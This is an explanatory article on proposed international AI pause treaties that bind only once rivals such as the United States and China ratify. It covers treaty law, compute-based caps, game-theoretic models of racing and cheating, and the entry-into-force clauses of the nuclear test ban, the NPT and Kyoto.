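# AI pauses and safety treaties that take effect only once rival states join

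## What it means for an AI limit to wait for rivals

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and politicians have proposed that governments halt or cap work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and efforts to build their successors. A government that stops alone gives an advantage to those that continue. Some proposals therefore let a state accept a limit now that binds it only once its rivals have accepted the same limit.

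Suppose Canada signs a treaty that forbids anyone in a member country to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing. The treaty takes effect only when the United States and China have both ratified it. Until then, a company in Toronto may still train a model above the cap, even if Canada has already ratified the treaty. If either the United States or China never ratifies it, the cap will never bind anyone.

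### From signature to a binding duty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at a conference requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule. States then sign the treaty, but signing a modern multilateral treaty rarely binds a state to its terms. According to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties, the usual "simple signature" shows only that a state intends to take a further step later.

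The step after signing is ratification. The time between the two lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The government then deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, who counts the states that have joined. A state that missed the signing can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even after Canada ratifies, the treaty may not be in force. Under the Vienna Convention, Canada would then be a "contracting State". It would become a "party", with a duty to perform the treaty in good faith, only once the treaty had entered into force for it. Article 24 lets the treaty itself set how and when it enters into force, so a drafter can include a joining trigger, a condition that makes the limit bind only when named states, or enough states, have accepted it. The 1996 nuclear test ban has a famous one. If the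 draft leaves the question open, the treaty must wait for every state that took part in negotiating it, which in effect gives each of them a veto.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, even after the treaty enters into force. If the clause names only the United States and China, the cap takes effect once both ratify. It then binds any other state that has already joined, such as Canada, but does not bind France until France joins.

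Between signing and entry into force, Article 18 would already oblige Canada to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that has only signed has this duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. On this point, the United Nations handbook cites the notifications that the United States and Israel sent about the International Criminal Court. A state that has ratified has the duty while entry into force is pending, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed".

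Article 18 would almost certainly restrain Canada less than the cap itself, because if it forbade everything that the treaty forbids, the waiting clause would have no effect. Arguably it would restrain more in the case of AI, because a model trained in a rush before the cap starts would still exist afterwards. A government that signed and then funded a crash programme of giant training runs would be closer to breaching Article 18 than one that merely left its companies alone. The words "unduly delayed" also weaken the duty, because Article 18 gives no number of years. A treaty that waits for a reluctant great power could wait for decades, after which a state that had ratified might argue that even this light duty had lapsed.

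States that want to do more than this before the treaty enters into force can agree to apply it provisionally. Article 25 allows them to apply all or part of it, and a state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Canada and its partners might start reporting large training runs to each other immediately and leave the cap for later. They would gain some data and a working office, but they would also take on a burden before their rivals had given anything, which a joining trigger is meant to prevent.

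### What a cap would count

Most drafts set their limit in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (A FLOP count is an amount of work. FLOP/s, the figure that describes hardware, is a speed.)

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and set out the reasons for basing limits on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, so training compute works as a first filter for models that need closer scrutiny. Compute also depends on physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, which makes it much easier to detect, measure and withhold than an algorithm.

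*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets its limit in FLOP. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks). It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict enough that it would have banned the training of both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by the paper's figures took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively.

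An H100, the Nvidia chip that supplied most AI supercomputer performance by mid-2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would take some 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand of them would take about twelve days. The largest AI supercomputer that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in March 2025, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, was xAI's Colossus, whose 200,000 chips would take under an hour and a half. Real training runs reach only a fraction of these speeds. Still, inspectors enforcing a cap at this level would have to know about clusters of a few thousand chips as well as the giant sites.

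Those who use this measure admit that it has faults. The link between compute and capability has been observed, but no scientific law guarantees it. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a disagreement over whether to count only the first and largest phase of training or to include later refinement and the computing a model uses when it answers. Alternatives, such as the quality of the training data or a forecast of the model's abilities, are harder to measure. The drafters also disagree on the threshold. The proposals for international agreements in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, while the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties above 10²⁵ and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶.

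A fixed compute cap becomes more permissive while a treaty waits to take effect, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their threshold on the day an agreement takes effect will be more capable, potentially much more, than models trained at that scale in 2025. A cap that Canada signed today could allow considerably more capable models by the time a holdout ratified. For this reason, some proposals include a way to revise the cap. One of the earliest, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, has the member states meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold.

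### Who holds the computing capacity

The United States and China are the states to wait for because they lead in frontier development and hold most of the hardware. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, puts the United States at roughly 75 percent of global AI computing capacity, China at 15 percent and the European Union at about 5 percent. The article gives no source. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, credits the same American figure to the research group Epoch AI, and it can be traced to the dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues published with Epoch in April 2025.

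The figures describe March 2025, so they were about eighteen months old when Miailhe used them. Pilz and colleagues state the American and Chinese shares directly. The European share can be calculated from their totals, which are 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the EU and 9.1 × 10²⁰ for the United States. They estimate that the dataset captures only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though they believe the distribution between countries is broadly right. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data, is more cautious about China and treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little is public about the country's computing infrastructure.

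Newer counts give China a smaller share of AI compute. According to a summary of 27 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's share is smaller still when measured by ownership. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure leaves out the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese firms rent and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI put at roughly a third of China's total compute in a median estimate of April 2026.

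On any of these counts, a cap without the United States misses most of the world's AI hardware. China's participation matters too, even though it has a modest share of the chips, because that share has been enough to keep Chinese developers close behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together and did nothing about anyone else, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough estimates from 2025, but they explain why a drafter might name two states in the trigger and still want every other state in the treaty.

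### Other things a limit can wait for

Acceptance by rivals is one of several possible conditions, and writers on AI often use "conditional" to describe limits with a danger trigger instead. Such a limit binds when AI reaches a stated level of capability or risk. Canada's cap, for example, would start when tests showed that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, whether or not China had joined. Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty is conditional in this sense, since a network of AI safety institutes could pause development that it judged too risky.

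Under a readiness trigger, a limit takes effect only once there is a way to check compliance. Canada's cap would start once inspectors could locate the large stocks of AI chips and tell what they were running. The motive is distrust, since a government that suspects its rival of a secret project gains little from the rival's signature if it has no way to look. A drafter can also combine conditions, requiring ratification by the United States and China as well as a working inspectorate before the limit begins.

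Some conditions are easier for states to dispute than others. A depositary can count ratifications, which leaves little to dispute. Danger is a matter of judgement, and the science of testing for it is young. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Readiness is also open to argument, since a state that wants delay can always ask for better inspection.

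The cap's number is separate from the trigger. A figure such as 10²⁴ FLOP determines what the treaty forbids once the trigger has brought it into force. A cap that is not conditional in any of these ways could still be in force for years without stopping anyone, if it were set far above anything developers were training.

A joining trigger also determines only when a treaty takes effect. Suppose China ratifies, the cap begins, and China then secretly trains a model that exceeds it. The trigger doesn't give Canada a right to withdraw or suspend the treaty. Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a state may do either only as the treaty or the Convention allows. A government that fears cheating therefore needs terms for leaving as well as joining, and a draft can contain either without the other.

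### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The best-known early call for a pause was an open letter that did not involve a treaty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

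Treaty proposals followed within the year, including Miotti and Wasil's global cap on compute. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a halt that might last for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China, though they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. In under three years, the requested pause had grown from months to decades, and advocates were appealing to two governments that distrust each other rather than to a handful of companies.

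In September 2026, days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the industry's disregard for the danger of AI, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to pace frontier development together. Others quickly agreed. Writing in The Korea Times, Miailhe considered the proposal a strong baseline that no single company could provide alone. He wrote that much would depend on how Chinese laboratories and Beijing responded.

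## The argument for promising restraint on condition, and the objections

The argument for signing a conditional limit starts from the claim that an unchecked AI race is bad for everyone in it, including the winner. A country that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage and changes little, but a conditional limit avoids this because it takes effect only once rivals join. A government therefore loses little by signing early and may gain a great deal.

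### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers below show how much each government values each result.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
| United States races | United States 4, China 0 | 1 each |

Without a treaty, the United States and China both race. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). China reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

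Now suppose each government can sign a cap that binds only when both have signed, and assume for the moment that both would keep it. If China refuses, the cap never binds, both race, and the United States gets 1 whether it signed or not. If China signs, the United States gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better if China signs. An unconditional pledge is riskier because it would leave the United States with 0 if China raced.

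The condition also removes the reward for staying out. China's promise doesn't bind until the United States joins, so the United States can't get the payoff of 4 by refusing to join while China stops.

None of this guarantees that both will sign. A government that is sure the other will refuse gets 1 whether or not it signs, so even a small drawback to signing, such as a fight in the Senate, could lead it to refuse.

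### When a signatory can cheat

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that both governments keep the promise. Suppose both have signed and the United States considers a secret training run. If nobody detects it, the United States gets 4. If China detects it, China goes back to racing and the United States gets 1. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. The payoff from complying is 3, which is higher than the payoff from cheating only if *p* is greater than one third.

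Below that level, signing can be worse than refusing. An honest signatory gets 0 if its rival cheats undetected, but would have gotten 1 in an open race.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a fuller model of a pause between a leading country and a follower. Its illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout and 1.0 for a race. Cheating gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a detection chance of about 32 percent is enough to deter it. The figure is close to one third because the payoffs are similar, so it isn't independent confirmation of that result. Gan also notes that at this threshold a state that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. A government worried about a reckless rival would want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence alone requires.

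Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. In Gan's model, computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. A follower that starts when the pause begins would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, compared with 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. Inspectors have to work harder to catch it in less time, and eventually the inspections cost more than the pause is worth to the countries paying for them. In the baseline example, that happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but the shrinking time for detection is a problem for any treaty meant to last for decades.

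McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, doubt that states would allow adequate checks, because inspectors would need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code that governments and companies would refuse to give. They also say that nations cheat on legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. If so, states would be strongly tempted to cheat and unlikely to be caught. Scher and colleagues' draft relies mainly on locating and monitoring chips, which would avoid some of this intrusion, though its research restrictions also call for interviews with scientists.

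### If racing alone pays less

The preferences change if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A government might value it that low if it thought the winner could lose control of what it had built. The United States then prefers to hold back if China does (3 instead of 2), but still prefers to race if China races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, and it has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

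Undetected cheating now brings 2, less than the 3 for compliance, so a signatory that expects the other to comply has no reason to cheat, even without inspectors.

States can still end up racing, but out of fear. Without a treaty, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. If *q* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better only when *q* is above one half. A joining trigger helps because neither side has to hold back first. Inspections would then mainly reassure each side that the other was still complying.

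In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of those who want to race to superintelligence and argue that the race looks like this second case. People who say the United States must win usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a rival that saw an American project nearing completion would have reason to attack it. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Its abilities would probably have to grow very quickly to give such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own government.

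In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 and the other payoffs are the same as in the changed example. The confidence a state needs before it holds back then falls from one in two to one in nine. They therefore believe verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

### Whether leaders would see the race as bad

Which version of the example applies depends on what leaders think winning is worth. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, makes the dividing line explicit. Let a joint pause be worth 0, a successful win *W*, and a catastrophe −*D*, and let *p* be the chance that a finished superintelligence causes the catastrophe. Racing alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is worse than a joint pause when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is therefore a stag hunt at any risk above 10 percent if catastrophe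 is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at any risk above 50 percent if the two are equal in size.

The damage from losing the race to a rival doesn't appear in that formula. It matters elsewhere, because the worse it is to lose, the more confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint before it will stop. A commenter on the post raised the better objection that some leaders may value winning enormously. If superintelligence is built soon, an ageing leader could live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

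Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar dependence in a preprint model that assigns a 15 percent risk of catastrophe to a win by a state that raced. They describe four situations:

- Both states race because they fear the other's first-mover advantage more than catastrophe.
- Both would pause if they could trust each other.
- Both prefer to pause whatever the other does.
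- The leader pauses while the state behind it races to overtake.

Their formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The rivals will race unless each regards catastrophe as at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. A conditional treaty is most useful between those two values, where each state wants to stop only if the other does too.

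*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, reaches a compatible result. Countries tend to speed up when the expected benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and cooperation becomes more stable when the risk is greater. But the paper's basic model assumes that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The model can therefore be used to compare careful and hasty development, but not to determine whether two countries would agree to build nothing. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

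Some critics reject the starting claim. McBride and Thierer think many fears about AI are overblown and that American leadership benefits the world. Someone who agrees with them might value an open race, with the United States ahead, at more than 3. Signing would then be a mistake even if China signed and complied, because the treaty would replace a better result with a worse one. The rule that signing is never worse than refusing therefore holds only for governments that prefer a joint halt to a joint race.

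Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give three reasons to prefer the halt: the United States might be overtaken, the race might start a war, or humans might lose control of the technology. The first reason challenges anyone who expects the United States to win, and it doesn't depend on AI itself being dangerous. They also judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American push to get there first could provoke China into racing.

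### What stopping alone would cost and achieve

Scher and colleagues estimate about six months for a lone American pause and perhaps a couple of years for a pact with China alone. They base these estimates on comparisons of existing models, and say it is unclear how far today's most advanced models are from superintelligence.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, makes the usual case against pausing before rivals do. According to Roussel and colleagues, it warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a route to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

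Katzke and Futerman show how a cautious government could reach the same conclusion. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. Washington will therefore build. A treaty that cut China's chance of building to less than 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if Washington's view of the technology stayed the same.

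Gan's model suggests that a lone pause might achieve more than the six-month figure implies. A follower learns much from the leader, so its progress slows as it approaches a leader that has stopped. In the model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If the leader pauses alone for those 12 months and uses them for safety research, the modeled risk of catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent.

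A joint pause can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. In the model, a lone leader would lose its position after 12 months, while a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. But these results depend on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme, and the lower figures deserve little weight if that assumption is doubtful. If both countries complete their programmes, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

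A country that pauses alone may achieve something if the pause is short and it uses the time well. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to pursue its own safety measures alongside cooperation. The case for waiting for rivals is stronger for a halt of years or decades, because no leading country could sustain one alone without being overtaken. Even a two-country halt of that length would need other states to join within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to attract them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions if those offers fail.

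### The cost of signing early

Until the condition is met, the drawbacks of signing are mostly political. The larger ones come when the treaty takes effect and inspectors arrive. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets.

This problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose civilian and military uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman accept that, for this reason, arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to single out because it would need enormous data centres. But a cap as low as Scher and colleagues' would also cover ordinary commercial models. A lower cap would require inspectors to see more of a country's normal business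 and make it harder for a government to say that it had lost little by signing.

### A cheap promise and a long wait

Rivals may also learn nothing about a government from a promise that requires no sacrifice. Katzke and Futerman call a public pledge to cooperate a relatively weak form of commitment, because a state that breaks it risks little beyond its credibility. They doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to national survival. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a reputation for keeping promises is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. In the worked example, a government that plans to cheat has at least as much reason to sign as an honest one, so a rival can't tell from the signature which kind it is dealing with.

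The best reply is that the treaty can work even if signing it doesn't signal sincerity. Signing was better than refusing in the example because both caps started together and each side could resume if it caught the other cheating. A government that wants to prove its sincerity can accept an extra burden, such as inspections of some of its own data centres before the cap begins. Refusal may be more informative than signature, since a state that refuses when signing would burden it so little probably prefers the race or distrusts the checks.

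A second complaint is that the condition gives every named holdout a veto. McBride and Thierer put the premise most bluntly, writing that global safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They note that China declined to sign even a non-binding document on military AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". If they are right about China, a treaty that waits for China will never start. A holdout could also demand concessions in return for its signature.

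A defender can answer that the veto covers only the treaty. When one state refuses, both get a payoff of 1, the same as if nobody had proposed a treaty. A treaty that took effect without the holdout would leave the signatories with a payoff of 0 if the holdout raced. Drafters can keep the list of required states short, and a holdout that would also prefer a joint halt loses by staying out. Still, the defender has to concede that the treaty may never take effect, and a government that relied on it alone would have no policy if Beijing refused.

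Waiting has its own risks, as Scher and colleagues explain in their case against pausing later, though they don't direct it at joining triggers. Nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments need more invasive measures, because they have to control its use as well as the training of new models. In the meantime, chips spread and states may build secret facilities. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has also fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for three years would allow models that would have needed 27 times as much computing when the state signed.

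A signatory could point to its promise and do nothing while all this happened. Defenders can reply that the condition delays only the cap, so the government remains free to regulate its own companies and fund safety research. Scher and colleagues also propose a staged implementation that begins with transparency and confidence-building. But this reply works only if governments take those steps, and signing might reduce the pressure to do so.

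### How a rival might read the offer

Each side could believe the other had designed the treaty against it. McBride and Thierer suspect that other countries use safety as a cover. They write that numerous countries are working together to "hamstring" American AI, and they expect rivals to use any American limits to catch up or move ahead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. Chinese officials could be just as suspicious of an American proposal. In Gan's model, a joint halt keeps the gap between the two countries fixed, so the follower agrees to remain second.

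A joining trigger partly answers this objection, because a state cannot use it to stop its rival without stopping itself, but the answer is weaker if the cap hurts one side more. A country with better algorithms or more hidden chips would lose less from the same limit, and a country that was behind might think it had one last chance to overtake. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement must accommodate the strategic interests of both powers, and they would make the United States and China the first members of the council that governs it. China would then have a say over later changes, but it would still be at a disadvantage from stopping in second place.

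### The nuclear record

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an article on the conservative news site the Free Beacon, treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. The treaty recognised five nuclear-armed states, and four more countries now have nuclear weapons. The article argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit their spread. Most American allies did not build them because they trusted the United States to defend them, while North Korea and Pakistan went ahead regardless.

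Those four countries are weaker evidence against a conditional AI treaty than they appear. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Their weapons show that a treaty cannot restrain states that stay out or leave, which is why a conditional limit would wait until the important rivals have joined. The count also doesn't show how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty. Gan points to a closer precedent, the strategic arms agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits together and worked out how to check each other's compliance.

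The Free Beacon's point about power is harder to answer. If allies gave up nuclear weapons because Washington protected them, an AI treaty would need to offer a comparable benefit, and the Free Beacon doubts that Washington can provide one. Scher and colleagues offer access to chips and security, backed by sanctions, so their plan relies on American and Chinese power as well as on law. The Free Beacon also argues that no sane leader would surrender advanced cyber defences when attacks are already common. A cap on new training would let a country keep its existing defensive tools but could prevent it from training a stronger model to meet a new attack. Governments would have to settle that question in the treaty before signing, because a state under attack would have a strong reason to break the limit.

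## How joining triggers are written, and what each would mean for AI

A conditional treaty has to state whose ratifications will bring it into force. Treaties on nuclear weapons and climate already contain several formulas for this, and an AI cap could borrow any of them. The formula determines which states can keep the cap from taking effect, and whether it could take effect while a serious rival is still racing to develop AI.

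### A list of named states

The 1996 ban on nuclear test explosions has the strictest trigger. Under Article XIV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), the ban takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have deposited their ratifications, but no sooner than two years after the treaty opened for signature. Ratifications by other countries don't count towards the trigger.

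The negotiators listed every state that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, and that appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. This rule covered countries that had nuclear weapons or might be able to build them, so the list includes Bangladesh and Vietnam as well as the United States and China.

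Thirty years later, nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, far more than most treaties need, but the ban is still not in force.

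Before the treaty opened for signature, India wanted it to include a timetable for complete nuclear disarmament. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the Western nuclear powers refused to negotiate a stronger preamble unless India committed to signing. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and the talks ended without one in August 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly then adopted the text by a vote, so the trigger named India, which had already rejected the deal.

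The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, and that President Biden formally reversed this, without any practical result. Russia revoked its own ratification to match the United States' status.

Even if the negotiators had listed only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China would still have kept the ban from taking effect. Anyone drafting an AI treaty would name the same two states first.

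The negotiators foresaw delay, so Article XIV lets a majority of the ratifying states call a conference if the treaty is not in force three years after it opened for signature. But the conference can only agree by consensus on ways to speed up ratification, and it cannot remove a state from the list. Nor can the treaty be amended to do so, because amendments require decisions by the parties, and there are no parties until the treaty enters into force. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference* (2001) lists 109 states at one such conference. Thirteen of the 44 required ratifications were missing then, and nine still are.

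For AI, the shortest useful list would contain the United States and China. Copying the test ban's reactor rule, by listing every state with very large AI data centres, would let many more states block the treaty from taking effect. Epoch AI's 2025 data include planned sites of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, France, India and South Korea. The list would also need a cut-off date. The test ban's list comes from reactor tables of 1995 and 1996, and a similar AI list would omit any country that became a leading developer after its cut-off.

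### Named states plus a number

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only after a few specific states and a set number of others had ratified it. Article IX requires ratification by the depositary governments and "forty other States signatory to this Treaty" (English text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). The IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970) identifies the depositaries as the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force twenty months later, on 5 March 1970.

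The same article defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. France and China had both done so, but the drafters left them out of the trigger, and neither joined until 1992. If the trigger had required all five nuclear powers to join, the treaty might have taken effect 22 years later.

An AI version might require the United States, China and any twenty other states to join. None of the twenty would have a veto, because another state could take its place. Requiring twenty more states would also widen membership from the start, which matters because Scher and colleagues expect a pact between two countries to hold off other developers for only a couple of years. But twenty states with no large data centres would meet the requirement, so it doesn't guarantee that the right countries join.

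The treaty's speed is also weaker evidence than it looks. The three named governments wanted the treaty, which let them keep their nuclear weapons while most other members promised never to acquire any. An AI cap, by contrast, would most restrain the governments it named.

### A share of the regulated activity

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries, has a two-part trigger in Article 25. At least 55 states had to ratify, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol would enter into force ninety days after both conditions were met. *Kyoto Protocol*, a booklet from the UN climate secretariat, includes a table of 1990 emissions for this purpose, so later changes in emissions could not affect whether the second condition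 was met.

The United States accounted for 36.1 percent of those emissions and Russia for 17.4 percent. After the United States refused to ratify, the remaining countries still held 63.9 percent, enough to meet the condition. Without Russia as well, they would have held only 46.5 percent, which was too little. Russia therefore gained a veto, even though the clause didn't name it. The encyclopedia article *Kyoto Protocol* says that Russia's parliament agreed to ratify in late 2004 and the protocol took effect in February 2005. The wait had lasted just over seven years, and the United States, the largest emitter in the group, still had not joined.

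### The same formula with compute shares

Suppose the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent. A cap takes effect when the states that have ratified it together hold a set share of the total.

| Threshold | Who must join | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Above 25%, up to 75% | The United States is enough | The United States |
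| Above 75%, up to 85% | The United States, plus China or enough other states | The United States |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | The United States and China | Either one |
| Above 90% | The United States, China and some other states | Either one |

If an AI treaty copied Kyoto's 55 percent threshold, American ratification alone would meet it. Even if the treaty also required 55 members, the other 54 could be countries with almost no AI chips. The cap would then bind the United States while China raced, which is the outcome valued at 0 for Washington in the earlier worked example.

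A threshold of 80 percent has the same weakness, because the United States and the European Union (roughly 5 percent) could bring the cap into force without China. Only a threshold above 85 percent would prevent this, because the shares of all countries except China add up to exactly 85 percent.

Any threshold above 25 percent protects China from having to stop while the United States races, because all countries other than the United States together hold only 25 percent. A Chinese negotiator could therefore accept a 60 percent threshold without that risk, while an American negotiator would have good reason to refuse it.

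#### When the shares move

The result depends on when the shares are measured. China can block a threshold only if the threshold is higher than 100 percent minus China's share. Epoch's customs-based estimate of October 2026 puts the United States at 72 percent and China at about 10 percent, which leaves 18 percent for the rest. These figures differ from the original shares partly because the method changed.

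Suppose the threshold is 86 percent. With the original shares, the cap takes effect only if both the United States and China join. With the newer shares, the United States could bring it into force without China if countries holding 14 of the remaining 18 points also joined. China would lose its veto unless the threshold were raised above 90 percent. The United States and China together would hold 82 percent, so they could no longer bring the cap into force on their own.

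Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031, and puts Europe at around 5 percent and the rest of the world outside the United States at around 11 percent. That leaves about 69 percent for the United States. China would regain its veto at the 86 percent threshold, but the United States and China together would have 84 percent and would need at least one more country to reach it.

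Drafters could avoid these shifts by fixing the shares on a set date, as Kyoto did, but in AI those shares would soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued for three years, quarterly sales would be almost sixteen times as large, and most of the world's AI hardware would be newer than the data used to decide who had to join.

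#### When chips abroad count for their owner

A clause also has to settle which country a chip belongs to. Epoch's data list OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner of the second phase of Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The cluster's chips would count toward the United Arab Emirates if assigned by location and toward the United States if assigned by ownership.

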